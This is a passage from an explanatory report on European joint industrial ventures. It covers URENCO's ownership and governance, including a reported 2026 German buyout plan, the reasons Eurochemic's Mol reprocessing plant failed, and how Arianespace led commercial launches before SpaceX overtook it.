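Dutch objections therefore delayed final approval for about nine months after the December compromise. They probably did not delay any uranium deliveries, because Benn told Parliament in June that none were due yet (Hansard 1978). But the British and Germans complained that the dispute was damaging URENCO's credibility as a supplier. In February 1980 a British minister reported that URENCO had signed the Brazilian contract but had so far supplied only British, German and Dutch power companies (Hansard 1980).

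### Thirteen years to a profit

URENCO first made a profit in 1983, thirteen years after its governments signed the treaty and six after the first commercial plants opened. The founders had expected a boom in nuclear power, but by 1977 demand for enriched uranium was about half of what the world's plants could produce. The United States and the Soviet Union were also selling enrichment cheaply.

Taxpayers covered most of the early costs. The Netherlands put in 1.2 billion guilders between 1970 and 1983, and West Germany 1.16 billion marks between 1970 and 1992, each somewhat more than half a billion euros at the later conversion rates. In 1976 the Dutch industrial shareholders announced that they had lost faith in the business and would invest no more. The Dutch state paid for the next expansion alone, and the firms' stake in UCN fell from 45 to 1.1 per cent. URENCO might not have survived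 its first decade with only private owners.

From the mid-1980s URENCO made money almost every year. Its centrifuges used much less electricity than the older American plants, so it could offer lower prices. It also benefited when the United States tried and failed to replace its ageing plants, first with laser enrichment and then with centrifuges. According to Bannink, URENCO's share of the world market rose from 7 per cent in 1985 to 19 per cent in 2004 and 32 per cent by about 2019. Much of this growth came from its technology and a weak competitor, so it is only limited evidence that the company was well organised.

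### One group from 1993

In August 1993 URENCO became the holding company for the plants at Capenhurst, Almelo and Gronau, and absorbed Centec. Each partner now owned a third of all three plants. Bannink's account of the company's structure gives no reason for the merger. Merging probably let the group fill an order from whichever plant had spare capacity. Capenhurst had also been in trouble. The British defence ministry cancelled a contract there in 1991, and the plant lost another 550 jobs a year later because of a poor market.

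The merger also gave each partner a stake in how the others' governments used their plants. Capenhurst had partly served the British military, and one section, opened in 1984, was meant to produce submarine fuel, although it never made highly enriched uranium. The British government had said that if it used URENCO's uranium in weapons, it would take it only from Capenhurst, not from Almelo or Gronau. That distinction was clearer before the merger, when Capenhurst was essentially a British plant.

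### Who can say no

The British and Dutch states each still own a third of URENCO, and E.ON and RWE each own a sixth. The German government owns no shares and has only its seat on the Joint Committee.

The board takes the main business decisions, including the budget, large plants and senior appointments. According to URENCO's *Annual report and accounts 2025*, each of the three shareholders (E.ON and RWE count as one) appoints two directors. All three must agree on an independent chair, and the board chooses the chief executive and the finance director, who also sit on it. Two shareholders acting together therefore appoint only four of the nine directors.

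Selling the company is harder, because a change of ownership needs the governments' consent, and a new structure also needs the shareholders' consent. On 22 April 2013 Reuters reported that Britain would go ahead with selling some or all of its one-third stake, after securing agreement from its Dutch and German partners. A month later the Dutch government announced that it wanted to sell too. Its finance minister argued that keeping a minority stake made no sense if Britain sold, given that private companies already held the German shares.

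All the owners were willing to sell, but they could not agree on what a buyer would get. The governments wanted commitments from buyers and continued control over sensitive matters. E.ON and RWE feared that the structure designed to secure this would reduce URENCO's value and make their shares in it almost impossible to sell. The governments could accept a lower price in return for security, but the two utilities had their own shareholders to consider. They refused the structure in 2016, ending years of negotiation, and by November the sale had effectively failed.

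RWE kept saying that it wanted to sell. E.ON's chief executive, Leonhard Birnbaum, said that his company could consider a sale only with the German government's consent (Käckenhoff and Hansen, *Medien*, Reuters, 13 November 2026). The utilities had been able to stop the governments' plan, but they needed the consent of the German government, which owned no shares, to carry out their own.

### Germany's plan to buy the German third

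In November 2026 several German newspapers reported that the federal government planned to buy out E.ON's and RWE's stakes in URENCO. The day before, a new 4-billion-euro item for buying and holding stakes in energy companies had appeared in the draft federal budget for 2027, but it did not name URENCO. People in the Bundestag, the German parliament, confirmed the plan to the news agency dpa, but there was no official confirmation. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte*, the finance and economy ministries, E.ON and RWE declined to comment, and URENCO said it generally did not discuss its ownership.

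The business newspaper Handelsblatt, citing government sources, reported a price of about 4 billion euros for the shares, according to *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund 2026). That would value the whole company at 12 billion. In 2009 the Dutch state paid 17 million euros for the last 1.1 per cent of UCN, which implies a value of about 1.5 billion for a third of URENCO. If the German purchase goes through near the reported price, E.ON and RWE may have done well to refuse the terms they were offered in 2016.

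The same Swedish report gives the aim as keeping an important fuel producer under European control, partly because of its role in Britain's nuclear deterrent. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that URENCO was to make highly enriched uranium for British submarines. dpa-AFX's *'Welt': Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden* (2026) says that military work, mainly at Britain's request, had caused unease at the German utilities E.ON and RWE. They also saw no strategic value in enrichment now that Germany had closed its nuclear power stations.

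A purchase would give all three governments both shares and a seat on the Joint Committee. They would then negotiate any new structure without a private owner concerned mainly with the price. But they would also have to settle any disagreement over submarine fuel among themselves, as both owners and supervisors, with no party whose interest was purely commercial.

### Building plants without settling who owns them

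URENCO grew despite all this, although the enrichment market went through a long slump. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, many Japanese reactors closed and few new ones opened elsewhere. URENCO's order book fell from more than 21 billion euros in 2010 to 10.6 billion in 2019. The company responded by building less than its permits allowed. Its plant at Eunice, New Mexico, had permission for 10 million separative work units (SWU) a year, but URENCO had installed only 4.9 million by the end of 2018. The SWU is the industry's measure of enrichment effort, and a million SWU is enough for about eight large reactors.

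Orders recovered as Western power companies turned away from Russian fuel and expected more demand, including from data centres. URENCO's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) put the order book at 27.3 billion euros in June 2026. URENCO's *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026) reported revenue of 2.1 billion euros and net income of 249 million. Revenue fell in the first half of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to the timing of deliveries. The company's annual report gives its capacity as 17.2 million SWU a year and its 2025 dividend as 300 million euros. The dividend exceeded that year's net income, but cash from operations covered both the dividend and investment. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Đức dự kiến chi 4 tỷ euro mua cổ phần tập đoàn*, citing the company, puts URENCO's market share at about a third, roughly the same as in 2019.

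The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) sets out how fast the new capacity is arriving:

- At Eunice, URENCO announced an expansion in 2023, began installing centrifuges in 2024 and had three new groups of them running by the end of 2025.
- At Almelo, it approved one new production line in 2023 and a second in 2025, which should start in 2030.
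- At Gronau, it is adding a smaller amount, and by August 2026 it had installed the first new centrifuges.

In June 2026 URENCO also decided to build another plant at Eunice, bringing its planned additions to 4.6 million SWU by 2036, more than a quarter of its present capacity. In 2025 the board held five scheduled meetings and nine more on particular matters. It could make large investment decisions between annual budgets, without a new treaty or a vote in three parliaments. URENCO also kept winning contracts, including one with the French power company EDF that it called its largest ever.

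Getting a licence has sometimes taken URENCO much longer than getting a decision from its board. Its American subsidiary first applied to build a plant in Louisiana in 1989, but the attempt failed after residents argued that the company had discriminated in choosing a poor area with a large African American population. A second attempt in Tennessee also failed, and the plant in New Mexico received its licence only in 2006. An ordinary private company would have faced the same regulator and much the same opposition.

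The decisions that URENCO's own structure slowed were about who should own it. Britain decided to sell its one-third stake in 2013, and more than thirteen years later the state still owns it. In that time URENCO has signed contracts that run into the 2040s, and its customers have had little reason to care which government or utility held the shares.

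## Why did Eurochemic fail?

Eurochemic's members remained free to build their own reprocessing plants, and three of its four largest shareholders did so. URENCO's partners, by contrast, had promised to use centrifuges commercially only through their joint companies. Eurochemic ran a small plant for eight years, closed it in 1974, and then spent more than eight years dealing with the waste.

### Why thirteen countries wanted one plant

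In the mid-1950s European governments expected to run short of energy. A 1956 study for the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, the forerunner of the OECD, estimated that by 1975 Western Europe would need to import the equivalent of 300 to 500 million tonnes of coal a year. The higher figure roughly matched the output of the region's own mines. Nuclear power seemed the obvious alternative, and planners thought it would need reprocessing, which recovers usable material from used fuel. As fuel is used, it builds up waste products that absorb neutrons and would eventually stop the reaction, so it has to be removed while it still contains uranium, along with new plutonium that might also serve as fuel one day.

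The Belgian government set out this reasoning in the bill asking parliament to approve the project (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention relative à la Constitution*, 1958). It also wanted to show that the six countries setting up Euratom would still work with the rest of Western Europe. The plant would suit Belgium's chemical and metal industries too.

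Twelve governments signed the Eurochemic convention on 20 December 1957, and it took effect on 27 July 1959. Lists of thirteen founders include Spain, which joined in 1959. Britain, which already had its own reprocessing plant at Windscale, stayed out.

### Shares, seats and vetoes

Eurochemic started with capital of one billion Belgian francs, about $20 million, in 400 shares. Its shareholders were governments and national bodies such as the French atomic energy commission (CEA). A government could transfer its shares to firms in its own country, and the other owners could not object, so industry could take part. Selling to a foreigner required the governments' approval.

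| Country | Shares at the founding | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, France | 68 each | 2 each |
| Belgium, Italy | 44 each | 2 each |
| Sweden | 32 | 1 |
| Netherlands, Switzerland | 30 each | 1 each |
| Denmark | 22 | 1 |
| Austria, Norway | 20 each | 1 each |
| Turkey, Portugal | 16 and 6 | 1 between them |

Shareholders paid a fifth of the price at the start, and the general meeting called in the rest as the company needed it. The board of fifteen ran the business. Above it was a Special Group of government representatives, which belonged to the European Nuclear Energy Agency, the body now called the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The Special Group used different majorities for different matters:

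- A simple majority could propose ways around practical difficulties or awkward national laws, but these proposals did not bind anyone.
- A three-quarters majority could settle complaints from directors or shareholders about fuel treatment and research. It could also approve most changes to the statutes, and any change in capital that altered the split between shareholders.
- Unanimity was necessary to change the company's purpose or the make-up of its board, to prolong its life beyond fifteen years, to treat fuel for outside countries, and to build a new plant or extend the existing one.

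The veto over new plants mattered because the founders saw the first plant as a beginning. The statutes told the company to look for economical ways to treat more fuel once members' demand was likely to exceed its capacity. The Belgian government called this a statement of intent, not an obligation. Any government could therefore stop Eurochemic from growing, including one whose own plant would lose customers to a larger Eurochemic.

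The founders seem to have expected competitors. They exempted the company from most Belgian taxes and from customs duties, but these exemptions would lapse after five years unless the Special Group agreed unanimously to extend them. According to the Belgian government, the time limit was partly meant to avoid harming businesses in the same field that had no such exemptions.

### Late, over budget and half empty

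The company was supposed to build the plant before 1961. The brochure *Eurochemic*, by Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that later took over the site, dates the laying of the first stone to 7 July 1960 and the official opening to 7 July 1966. In the meantime the construction budget rose by two-thirds, from $21.4 million to $35.75 million.

The extra money changed the balance between the owners. Belgium's share grew from 11 per cent at the founding (about $2.2 million) to 14.3 per cent (about $5.1 million), and the combined share of Belgium, France and West Germany went from 45 per cent to more than half. The other members as a group must therefore have put in a smaller proportion of the new money than of the original capital, though the figures don't show whether the smaller countries refused to pay their full part or could not afford to.

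Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. Operators cannot stand next to used fuel, so the plant consisted of forty separate cells behind concrete walls up to a metre and a half thick. Contractors from the member countries built different parts of it, and staff of many nationalities sometimes had trouble understanding one another. Belgoprocess counts the plant's working life from 1966, but according to one of its captions, regular operations began only in 1968, after two years of training and finishing work.

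By the end of 1974 the plant had treated 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium fuel, of which 95.5 tonnes came from commercial reactors. It had also treated 30.6 tonnes of highly enriched fuel from research reactors. The plant could handle at most 60 tonnes a year. Over eight years it averaged about 26.5 tonnes, or 44 per cent of that, and if regular work started only in 1968 the average was still around half. (Research-reactor fuel may take more work per tonne, so the plant was possibly busier than this suggests.)

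Each reactor had its own design, so fuel arrived in many different lengths and alloys, which complicated the work. The variety suited a research project, but a factory would have done better with large batches of one type.

### Was the plant too small?

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996), a notice announcing a book by the historian Jean-Marc Wolff, attributes the failure to the plant's small size and competition from national reprocessing projects. The European Union's archives repeat this explanation almost word for word, so they are not an independent source. Eurochemic said only that it had closed the plant "for economical reasons".

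Figures in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976), which concerned Eurochemic's competitors, support the first reason. The Commission estimated that reprocessing a kilogram of fuel would cost well under half as much in a plant treating 1,500 tonnes a year as in one treating 300. The larger plant required less than twice the capital for five times the capacity. Eurochemic's plant had only a fifth of the smaller plant's capacity.

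The Commission also estimated that about 80 per cent of the cost of a full plant was fixed, mostly repayment of construction costs. Suppose a full plant's costs are 100 francs per kilogram, of which 80 are fixed. At 44 per cent of capacity, the fixed cost rises to about 182 francs per kilogram and the total to just over 200. Eurochemic's costs per kilogram were therefore high both because the plant was small and because it ran well below capacity. The Commission's estimates apply only roughly to the plant at Mol, because they were made for large future plants, but they leave little doubt that it could not have covered its full costs.

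However, the founders chose this size knowing that it was a pilot plant. The plant's size explains why it lost money but not why the members never built a larger one together.

### Competition from the owners

France had its own reprocessing plant at Marcoule before work at Mol began, and opened a much larger one at La Hague in the same year as Eurochemic. West Germany followed in 1971. The European Nuclear Society gives these capacities:

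| Plant | Opened | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoule, France | 1958 | 600 |
| Sellafield, Britain | 1964 | 1,500 |
| La Hague, France | 1966 | 800 |
| Mol (Eurochemic) | 1966 | 60 |
| Karlsruhe, West Germany | 1971 | 35 |

Italy had a pilot plant too, with a capacity of about 25 tonnes.

The comparison with La Hague overstates how directly the two plants competed. In those years the large French and British plants mainly reprocessed metal fuel from their countries' own gas-cooled reactors. Most of the new power stations elsewhere in Europe used uranium oxide fuel, and in the Commission's table for 1975 only Karlsruhe had capacity to reprocess it.

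Karlsruhe is the more revealing case because it was smaller than Mol. If only size had mattered, West Germany should have sent its fuel to Mol and helped to fill the joint plant, of which it was one of the two largest owners. But according to the Commission, the German government wanted to turn its own research into an industry, and most European governments thought they needed to master reprocessing themselves.

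Supporting a national plant was also fairly cheap for each country. Reprocessing accounted for at most 7 per cent of the cost of nuclear fuel and less than 3 per cent of the cost of electricity, so a country could pay far too much for it without noticeably raising electricity bills. Public authorities controlled most of the power companies that bought reprocessing. The Commission thought this could push each country towards a plant of its own, though it noted that the companies had kept a good deal of independence.

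Owning part of Eurochemic did little to change these incentives. With 17 per cent of the shares, France would bear only 17 francs of every 100 that Mol lost when a contract went to La Hague, while a French plant gained all 100. Any small owner that sent fuel to Mol would likewise receive only a small share of the gain, so only a country that held a majority, or was bound by a promise like the one in the Treaty of Almelo, would have had a strong reason to do so.

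France and Germany competed with Eurochemic while remaining shareholders. Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1980* (1981) still lists both, six years after the plant closed, so Belgoprocess cannot be right in a legal sense that they "quit the partnership" soon after it opened. Staying was arguably worse for Eurochemic than leaving, because they kept their vetoes over any new plant. There seems to be no record of a government using that veto. It may not have been necessary, since a larger plant would also have needed fuel and money from the same countries.

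### Did cheaper plants undercut it?

National plants may well have charged less than Eurochemic needed to. According to the Commission, public authorities had paid for all the research behind the European plants and for all or most of their construction, so their operators did not have to recover the full cost from customers. But neither the Commission nor the Nuclear Energy Agency reports what Eurochemic or its competitors charged, or names a contract that Eurochemic lost on price. Competitors' low prices may have contributed to Eurochemic's failure, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on size and national competition.

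### The cartel of 1971

On 12 October 1971 British Nuclear Fuels, the CEA and a German company called KEWA agreed to set up United Reprocessors GmbH, each holding a third of the capital. They would sell all their reprocessing of oxide fuel through this company, which would set one price and divide the work between their plants. The agreement also limited what each partner could build. Britain and France would not go above 800 tonnes a year each without the others' consent, and KEWA would wait until those two plants were full, in about 1981 or 1982, before opening a 1,500-tonne plant.

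The European Commission exempted the agreement from the competition rules in December 1975, backdated to the day it was signed. The Commission feared that without coordination, governments would pay for plants that were too small or built too early. The exemption would end once the three plants had been reasonably full for two years, or at the end of 1986 at the latest.

Eurochemic's board decided in November 1971, a month after the agreement, to close the plant. The timing suggests that the cartel may have caused the closure. One of Eurochemic's two largest shareholders had just promised to do its oxide fuel business only through a different joint company, and the growth would be in oxide fuel. German power companies could also expect to have their fuel reprocessed at La Hague and later at a large plant in Germany.

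Eurochemic's plant had been half empty for years before the United Reprocessors agreement, so the cartel cannot explain the losses from those years. A cartel that raises prices usually helps firms outside it, since they can charge slightly less and still profit. The agreement was also open to other European companies with a serious interest in reprocessing, which could together hold up to a quarter of the capital. United Reprocessors had to try to bring in anyone who committed money to a new plant.

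Another reason for the timing is that Eurochemic's founders had given it a life of fifteen years, which would end in July 1974. Extending it required every government's consent, so the board had to decide at about that time whether to carry on. I would guess that the cartel and the closure both came from a judgement that Europe needed a few large plants and that Mol would not be one of them, but no document from the company or the Commission establishes a link.

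Some people still hoped for a European plant at Mol, and the Commission's decision mentions a plan to replace the old one with a 300-tonne plant, half of which would open in 1981. By the Commission's figures, the new plant would have cost more than twice as much per kilogram as a 1,500-tonne plant, and it was never built. The old plant had closed just before a shortage. The Commission expected Europe's reactors to produce 135 tonnes of oxide fuel for reprocessing in 1975, when only Karlsruhe's 40 tonnes of capacity was available.

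### Did arguments over the budget bring it down?

Yearly budget disputes are the least supported explanation for Eurochemic's closure, because neither the company nor the Nuclear Energy Agency names them as a reason. Members subscribed capital, which the company then called in, instead of voting a contribution every year as CERN's members do. The shift in shareholdings shows that some members were more willing than others to add capital.

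### Who paid for the waste

After the plant closed, Eurochemic still had to treat and store the radioactive waste left by eight years of reprocessing, so the governments extended the company's life to July 1979.

More than 190 employees stayed on to maintain the plant in case it reopened. A convention that took effect on 30 October 1978 provided for Eurochemic to hand the site to a Belgian company or public body and fixed what Eurochemic still owed Belgium. The Belgian government was considering restarting the plant for the country's own fuel, but in 1981 it had still not decided.

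In 1981 Eurochemic mixed liquid waste into bitumen and packed it in drums. Its report for that year lists 1,414 cubic metres of waste treated this way and 7,908 drums in storage. That December, a chemical reaction set fire to the contents of four drums, with limited consequences.

Belgium founded Belgoprocess in 1984 to take over the site and gave up the idea of reprocessing there in 1985. According to Belgoprocess' *Milestones*, the company's shares passed to NIRAS, the national agency for radioactive waste, in 1986. Eurochemic lasted until its liquidation in 1990, when the Nuclear Energy Agency's history of the company ends.

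Dismantling took far longer than reprocessing had. Belgoprocess practised on two storage buildings in 1989 and started on the main plant in 1990. It later expected to finish in 2012. Workers had to wear protective suits and breathing apparatus, and the work was so strenuous that they could do it for at most two hours a day. They removed the most radioactive spots first, cut out the metal with plasma torches and then shaved the surface off the concrete walls.

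Belgoprocess says the thirteen countries drew up a budget that allowed the Belgian government to pay for the dismantling, but not how much each country gave. The number thirteen suggests that the Netherlands and Turkey contributed even though they had left the company. An ordinary shareholder can lose its investment and owe nothing more, but governments could hardly abandon a radioactive building in a friendly country. Belgium was in the weakest position, because the waste would stay on its territory whether or not the others kept paying.

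### What the members learned

Eurochemic did well at training and research. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency credits it with an outstanding contribution to nuclear chemistry in Europe. In 1966 the plant employed 378 people of thirteen nationalities, and some of the early staff later held senior posts in nuclear companies and international organisations. Firms from the member countries learned how to build a reprocessing plant, and Belgoprocess later gained experience by dismantling it, the first civil reprocessing plant to be taken apart.

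These accounts come from Eurochemic's parent agency and from the company that inherited its site, and both have reason to describe it favorably. They do not show how many specialists went on to work in reprocessing, or whether national laboratories could have trained them for less. Still, $35.75 million shared among thirteen countries was not much for a working plant and trained chemists. For Denmark or Norway, which never built a reprocessing industry, Eurochemic was probably the only way to get that experience.

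The training also made it easier for members to do without the company. Engineers who had learned the process at Mol could take their knowledge home, and members had a right to the research results, which they could enforce through the Special Group. It is hard to say how much Mol contributed to the plants at Karlsruhe and in Italy, since Germany and Italy also had their own research programmes.

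A country that knows how to reprocess spent fuel can also extract plutonium for bombs. Eurochemic separated 677 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than eighty bombs at eight kilograms each, the rough amount that international inspectors assume one bomb requires. When the company began, none of its members had nuclear weapons, but some had not ruled them out, and Sweden and Switzerland were studying the option.

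The governments' security rules covered plutonium and equipment but could not cover what chemists remembered after going home. On the day the governments signed the Eurochemic convention, they also signed one on security control, which let the European agency inspect joint plants to make sure that nobody used them for military purposes. If a country broke the rules, the agency could stop supplies and demand the return of what it had already delivered. The country could appeal to a court of seven independent judges.

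France is the only member to have built nuclear weapons, and it tested its first bomb in 1960, six years before Mol opened, so there is no sign that Eurochemic gave any member a bomb. The remaining worry is that it spread the skill of reprocessing. The Acronym Institute's *Multinational Alternatives and Nuclear Nonproliferation* introduces an older essay on shared plants as a possible way to forestall nationally owned ones. Eurochemic did not forestall them in France, West Germany or Italy. URENCO's partners later let other countries host centrifuges without learning how to make them, but Eurochemic could not have worked that way, because learning to reprocess fuel was one of the main reasons its members joined.

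## How did Arianespace win commercial launches, and why did SpaceX overtake it?

Arianespace's owners, unlike Eurochemic's, had no competing product. The aerospace firms and the space agency that owned it all worked on the same rocket, Ariane, and no European government had another. Arianespace led in commercial launches from the 1980s until the mid-2010s, when SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, overtook it.

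### From government programme to company

In 1973, European governments agreed to develop Ariane because they depended on American rockets. In *Message concernant la phase de production des lanceurs européens ARIANE*, the Swiss Federal Council (1981) told its parliament that the United States had reserved the right to set conditions for each launch of a European commercial satellite. France paid 63.9 per cent of the development cost, West Germany 20.1 per cent and eight other countries the remaining 16 per cent. CNES, the French space agency, led the technical work.

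The European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental organisation, later took over the programme, and in 1978 its council ordered six rockets for paying customers. During the negotiations over that order, many governments concluded that ESA's procedures for decisions and funding were too rigid for a business. The Swiss delegates disagreed, arguing that ESA could run the business and that open government backing would help sales abroad. France shared their view until it became clear that West Germany wanted to leave production mainly to industry. In 1979 France proposed a shareholder-owned company under French law.

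The founders registered Arianespace on 26 March 1980, three months after Ariane's first test flight succeeded. According to a founder's account in Via Satellite (2026), they hurried because a failed launch might have scared off some of the industrial partners. The second test flight did fail on 23 May, two months after they registered the company.

CNES, the French space agency, held 34 per cent of Arianespace's shares, and other French owners held about 25 per cent. German firms and banks held 19.6 per cent, and investors from nine other countries held the rest. The share capital was 120 million francs, less than the 175 million a customer would pay for one full launch. The company could start with so little capital because governments had already paid for the rocket.

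### What the governments promised

Only Switzerland and the Netherlands thought that the governments' 1980 declaration amounted to a treaty. Under the English text in JAXA's *Commitments of the Participants*, the governments promised:

- to let Arianespace use ESA's equipment, and the patents and know-how from the development programme, free of charge;
- to prefer Ariane for their national space programmes, unless it was unreasonably worse on cost, reliability or suitability;
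- to help pay for the launch site in French Guiana;
- to consult one another if technical or financial trouble threatened the company.

In return, Arianespace had to give ESA's satellites priority and keep the existing division of work between countries as far as possible. It also paid a launch-site fee of 1 per cent of the price for the first twenty launches, rising to 5 per cent after the thirtieth. If a launch caused damage, Arianespace would repay the French government up to 400 million francs, and France would bear anything beyond that.

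The governments kept some control over who could buy a launch, but much less than URENCO's governments have over centrifuges. Under the 1973 rules, two-thirds of the governments had to approve the terms of sales to outside countries. Under the declaration, a sale instead went ahead unless two-thirds of the governments voted to ban it as contrary to peaceful use. The governments voting for a ban also had to have paid at least 15 per cent of the development cost between them. The eight smaller contributors had paid 16.01 per cent, so if they all voted together they could stop a sale that France and West Germany wanted.

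The whole procedure could take at most ten weeks. A government that lost the vote could dissociate itself from the launch, but it could not stop firms in other countries from making the parts its own industry would have supplied. Switzerland opposed these looser rules, but the other governments wanted to restrict the company as little as possible and thought states would launch military satellites on their own rockets anyway.

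### How Arianespace came to lead the market

NASA planned to launch commercial satellites on the Space Shuttle, which was late and over budget. The Swiss government thought this left a gap for conventional rockets such as Ariane. By late 1981 Intelsat, which bought launches competitively, had ordered three from Arianespace, and several American telecommunications companies had taken options. Arianespace had 1.4 billion francs of orders and nine rockets in production. It made its first launch as a commercial operator on 22 May 1984, for the American company GTE, according to the company history *Arianespace SA*.

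Europe and the United States both subsidised their rockets. Arianespace's prices had to cover building and launching each rocket but left out the cost of developing it. The United States left out development costs too. It also built three Shuttles for regular service with public money and charged customers far less than each early flight cost. The declaration let Arianespace cut its prices for outside customers in response, but the company bore any loss.

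Arianespace also saved customers money by launching two satellites at once. In its 1980 price list, it charged 150 million francs (in 1978 francs) to launch one satellite that used half the rocket's capacity, but 95 million if the satellite shared the flight. Two such customers together paid 190 million, more than the 175 million Arianespace charged for a single large satellite.

After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the American government stopped using the Shuttle for ordinary commercial satellites. American manufacturers had been running down production of their older rockets and needed time to restart it. Arianespace already had a working rocket and a full order book. According to ESA's *Arianespace at Europe's Spaceport*, it won more than half of the commercial satellite market. Ariane 4, its main rocket in the 1990s, flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003 and failed only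 three times. By the start of 2015, Arianespace had launched more than half of the commercial satellites in service. It had only 329 employees because its suppliers built the rockets.

The Shuttle's troubles gave Arianespace its opening, but it needed a reliable rocket to keep customers through the 1990s, when American rockets were back on sale. Its business then suffered when the market for telecommunications satellites slumped around 2001 and a more powerful version of Ariane 5 failed on its first flight in December 2002. European governments agreed to contribute close to a billion euros over several years, mainly to cover fixed costs. They were subsidising Arianespace's operations well before SpaceX's first launch.

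### Geographical return

ESA's members expect their national industries to receive contracts roughly in proportion to what each government pays. This rule, called geographical return, applied to manufacturing Ariane as well as developing it. According to AIAA's *Production and Launch Operations*, about fifty European companies built the rockets for Arianespace. France's share of the work fell from 50.6 per cent on Ariane 4 to 42.1 per cent on Ariane 5, while Italy's rose from 6.0 to 14.1 per cent. These changes followed what each country had paid for development, whether or not its factories had become cheaper.

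Suppose three countries pay for a new rocket. The cheapest suppliers, most of them in country A, could build each one for 100 million euros. To match each country's share of the work to its contribution, the company moves 10 million euros of work to country B and 20 million to country C. The new suppliers charge 20 per cent more because they make smaller batches and need their own tools.

| Country | Share of development cost | Work if the cheapest suppliers win | Work with geographical return |
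|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €80 million | €50 million |
| B | 30% | €20 million | €32 million |
| C | 20% | none | €24 million |
| Total | 100% | €100 million | €106 million |

The rocket costs 6 per cent more. If the new suppliers charged 50 per cent more, it would cost 15 per cent more. That matters in a competitive market, but it is a modest increase.

The arrangement was also difficult to change, a drawback that is harder to measure. Under the renewed declaration of 1990, printed in Tractatenblad's *Declaration by certain European governments on the Ariane launcher production phase* (1991), Arianespace had to keep the division of work that came out of the development programmes. It could seek other bids only if a supplier's offer was unreasonable on price, quality or delivery, and it first had to notify that supplier's government and look for a solution. Even then, the existing supplier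 could match the best financial offer and had priority over equivalent bids, so a new firm had little reason to spend money preparing a cheaper bid.

As at Eurochemic, small shareholdings did little to change the owners' incentives. The German engineering firm MAN owned 7.9 per cent of Arianespace, so if it overcharged the company, it would bear only 7.9 per cent of the excess.

### Ariane's cheaper competitor

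SpaceX also had government help. In 2008 NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and this provided income while the company looked for commercial customers. But SpaceX chose its own design and suppliers. Its Falcon 9 rocket used nine similar engines on the first stage and another on the second, and SpaceX made most of the parts itself. The company said the first version cost about $300 million to develop, and NASA checked that figure.

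By 2014 SpaceX was advertising a Falcon 9 launch for about $60 million. An Ariane 5 flight cost well over twice as much, but it usually carried two satellites, so the difference per satellite was smaller. Pairing satellites had become awkward because Arianespace had to find a large one and a smaller one that were ready at about the same time. In 2014 SpaceX won about as many contracts to launch commercial geostationary satellites as Arianespace did. Arianespace still launched more often in 2015, with twelve flights to SpaceX's seven, but in 2017 SpaceX flew eighteen times and Arianespace eleven.

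SpaceX took much of the market while its rockets, like Ariane, still flew only once, so reusing rockets cannot explain why Arianespace first lost customers. SpaceX did not land a first stage, or booster, until December 2015, or refly one until March 2017. Reuse later helped it launch far more often than anyone else. *SpaceX launches classified Space Force mission on 2nd leg of spaceflight doubleheader* (Wall, 2026) reports that one Falcon 9 booster made its 27th flight in November 2026.

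### Choosing and building Ariane 6

The governments spent two years deciding how to respond. In 2012 France wanted a new rocket, while Germany preferred to improve Ariane 5, and ministers put off the final choice. In December 2014 they chose Ariane 6. Each rocket could be used only once, like its predecessors, but would cost roughly half as much to build and launch. They expected the first flight in 2020.

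The governments also let industry take more control. Airbus and Safran, which made most of Ariane, combined their rocket businesses in a joint company, now called ArianeGroup. It bought the Arianespace shares held by CNES, the French space agency, and owned 74 per cent of the company by early 2017, according to the company profile *Arianespace*. The split of ownership between countries hardly changed, with French-based companies holding 64.1 per cent and German ones 19.85 per cent. But Ariane's main manufacturer now controlled the company that sold its launches, and CNES no longer had a stake in either.

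This should have made it easier to cut costs, because one group could plan the design, production and prices together. But ArianeGroup was still bound by geographical return. ArianeGroup (2022) counted more than 600 companies in 13 countries working on Ariane 6. That figure is not comparable with the fifty companies that built earlier Arianes, because it includes many small subcontractors, but it shows that production was still spread widely. In March 2026, for example, Airbus's factories in Spain won an order for carbon-fibre structures for 27 rockets (ASDNews, *ArianeGroup and Airbus Defence and Space Sign a Major Supplier Contract*, 2026).

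Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024, four years late. Ariane 5 had retired a year earlier, and Russia had withdrawn its Soyuz rockets from French Guiana after invading Ukraine. In the meantime, Europe had to buy launches from SpaceX for some of its public satellites.

### Launches and subsidies compared

In 2025 Falcon 9 flew about forty times as often as Ariane 6. The Falcon figures come from Wall, *A vision of the future* (2026), and the Ariane figures from Air & Cosmos, *Arianespace vise 7 à 8 vols Ariane 6 en 2026* (2026), and Parsonson, *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December* (2026).

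| Year | Falcon 9 launches | Ariane 6 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 132 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 4 |
| 2026, to the end of November | 125 | 5 |

Roughly three-quarters of the Falcon 9 flights in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service. Excluding those flights, SpaceX still made about forty, compared with four for Ariane 6. Arianespace also sold a few flights on Vega-C, a smaller Italian rocket, but the rocket's builder, Avio, is taking over those sales.

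Arianespace had hoped for seven or eight Ariane 6 flights in 2026. A fault in a turbopump, which feeds fuel to an engine, limited it to six, according to SatNews' *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026). The sixth is due on 17 December. Every Ariane 6 flight so far has reached orbit, although the first did not complete the last part of its mission.

Arianespace does not publish its prices. TecnoAndroid's *Ariane 6, l'ESA congela il Block 3* estimates them at 80 to 100 million euros a flight. It also reports that Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, confirmed that governments would have to add 32 to 38 million euros per launch at nine launches a year. This public money would total about 290 to 340 million euros a year and cover roughly a quarter to a third of the cost of each flight.

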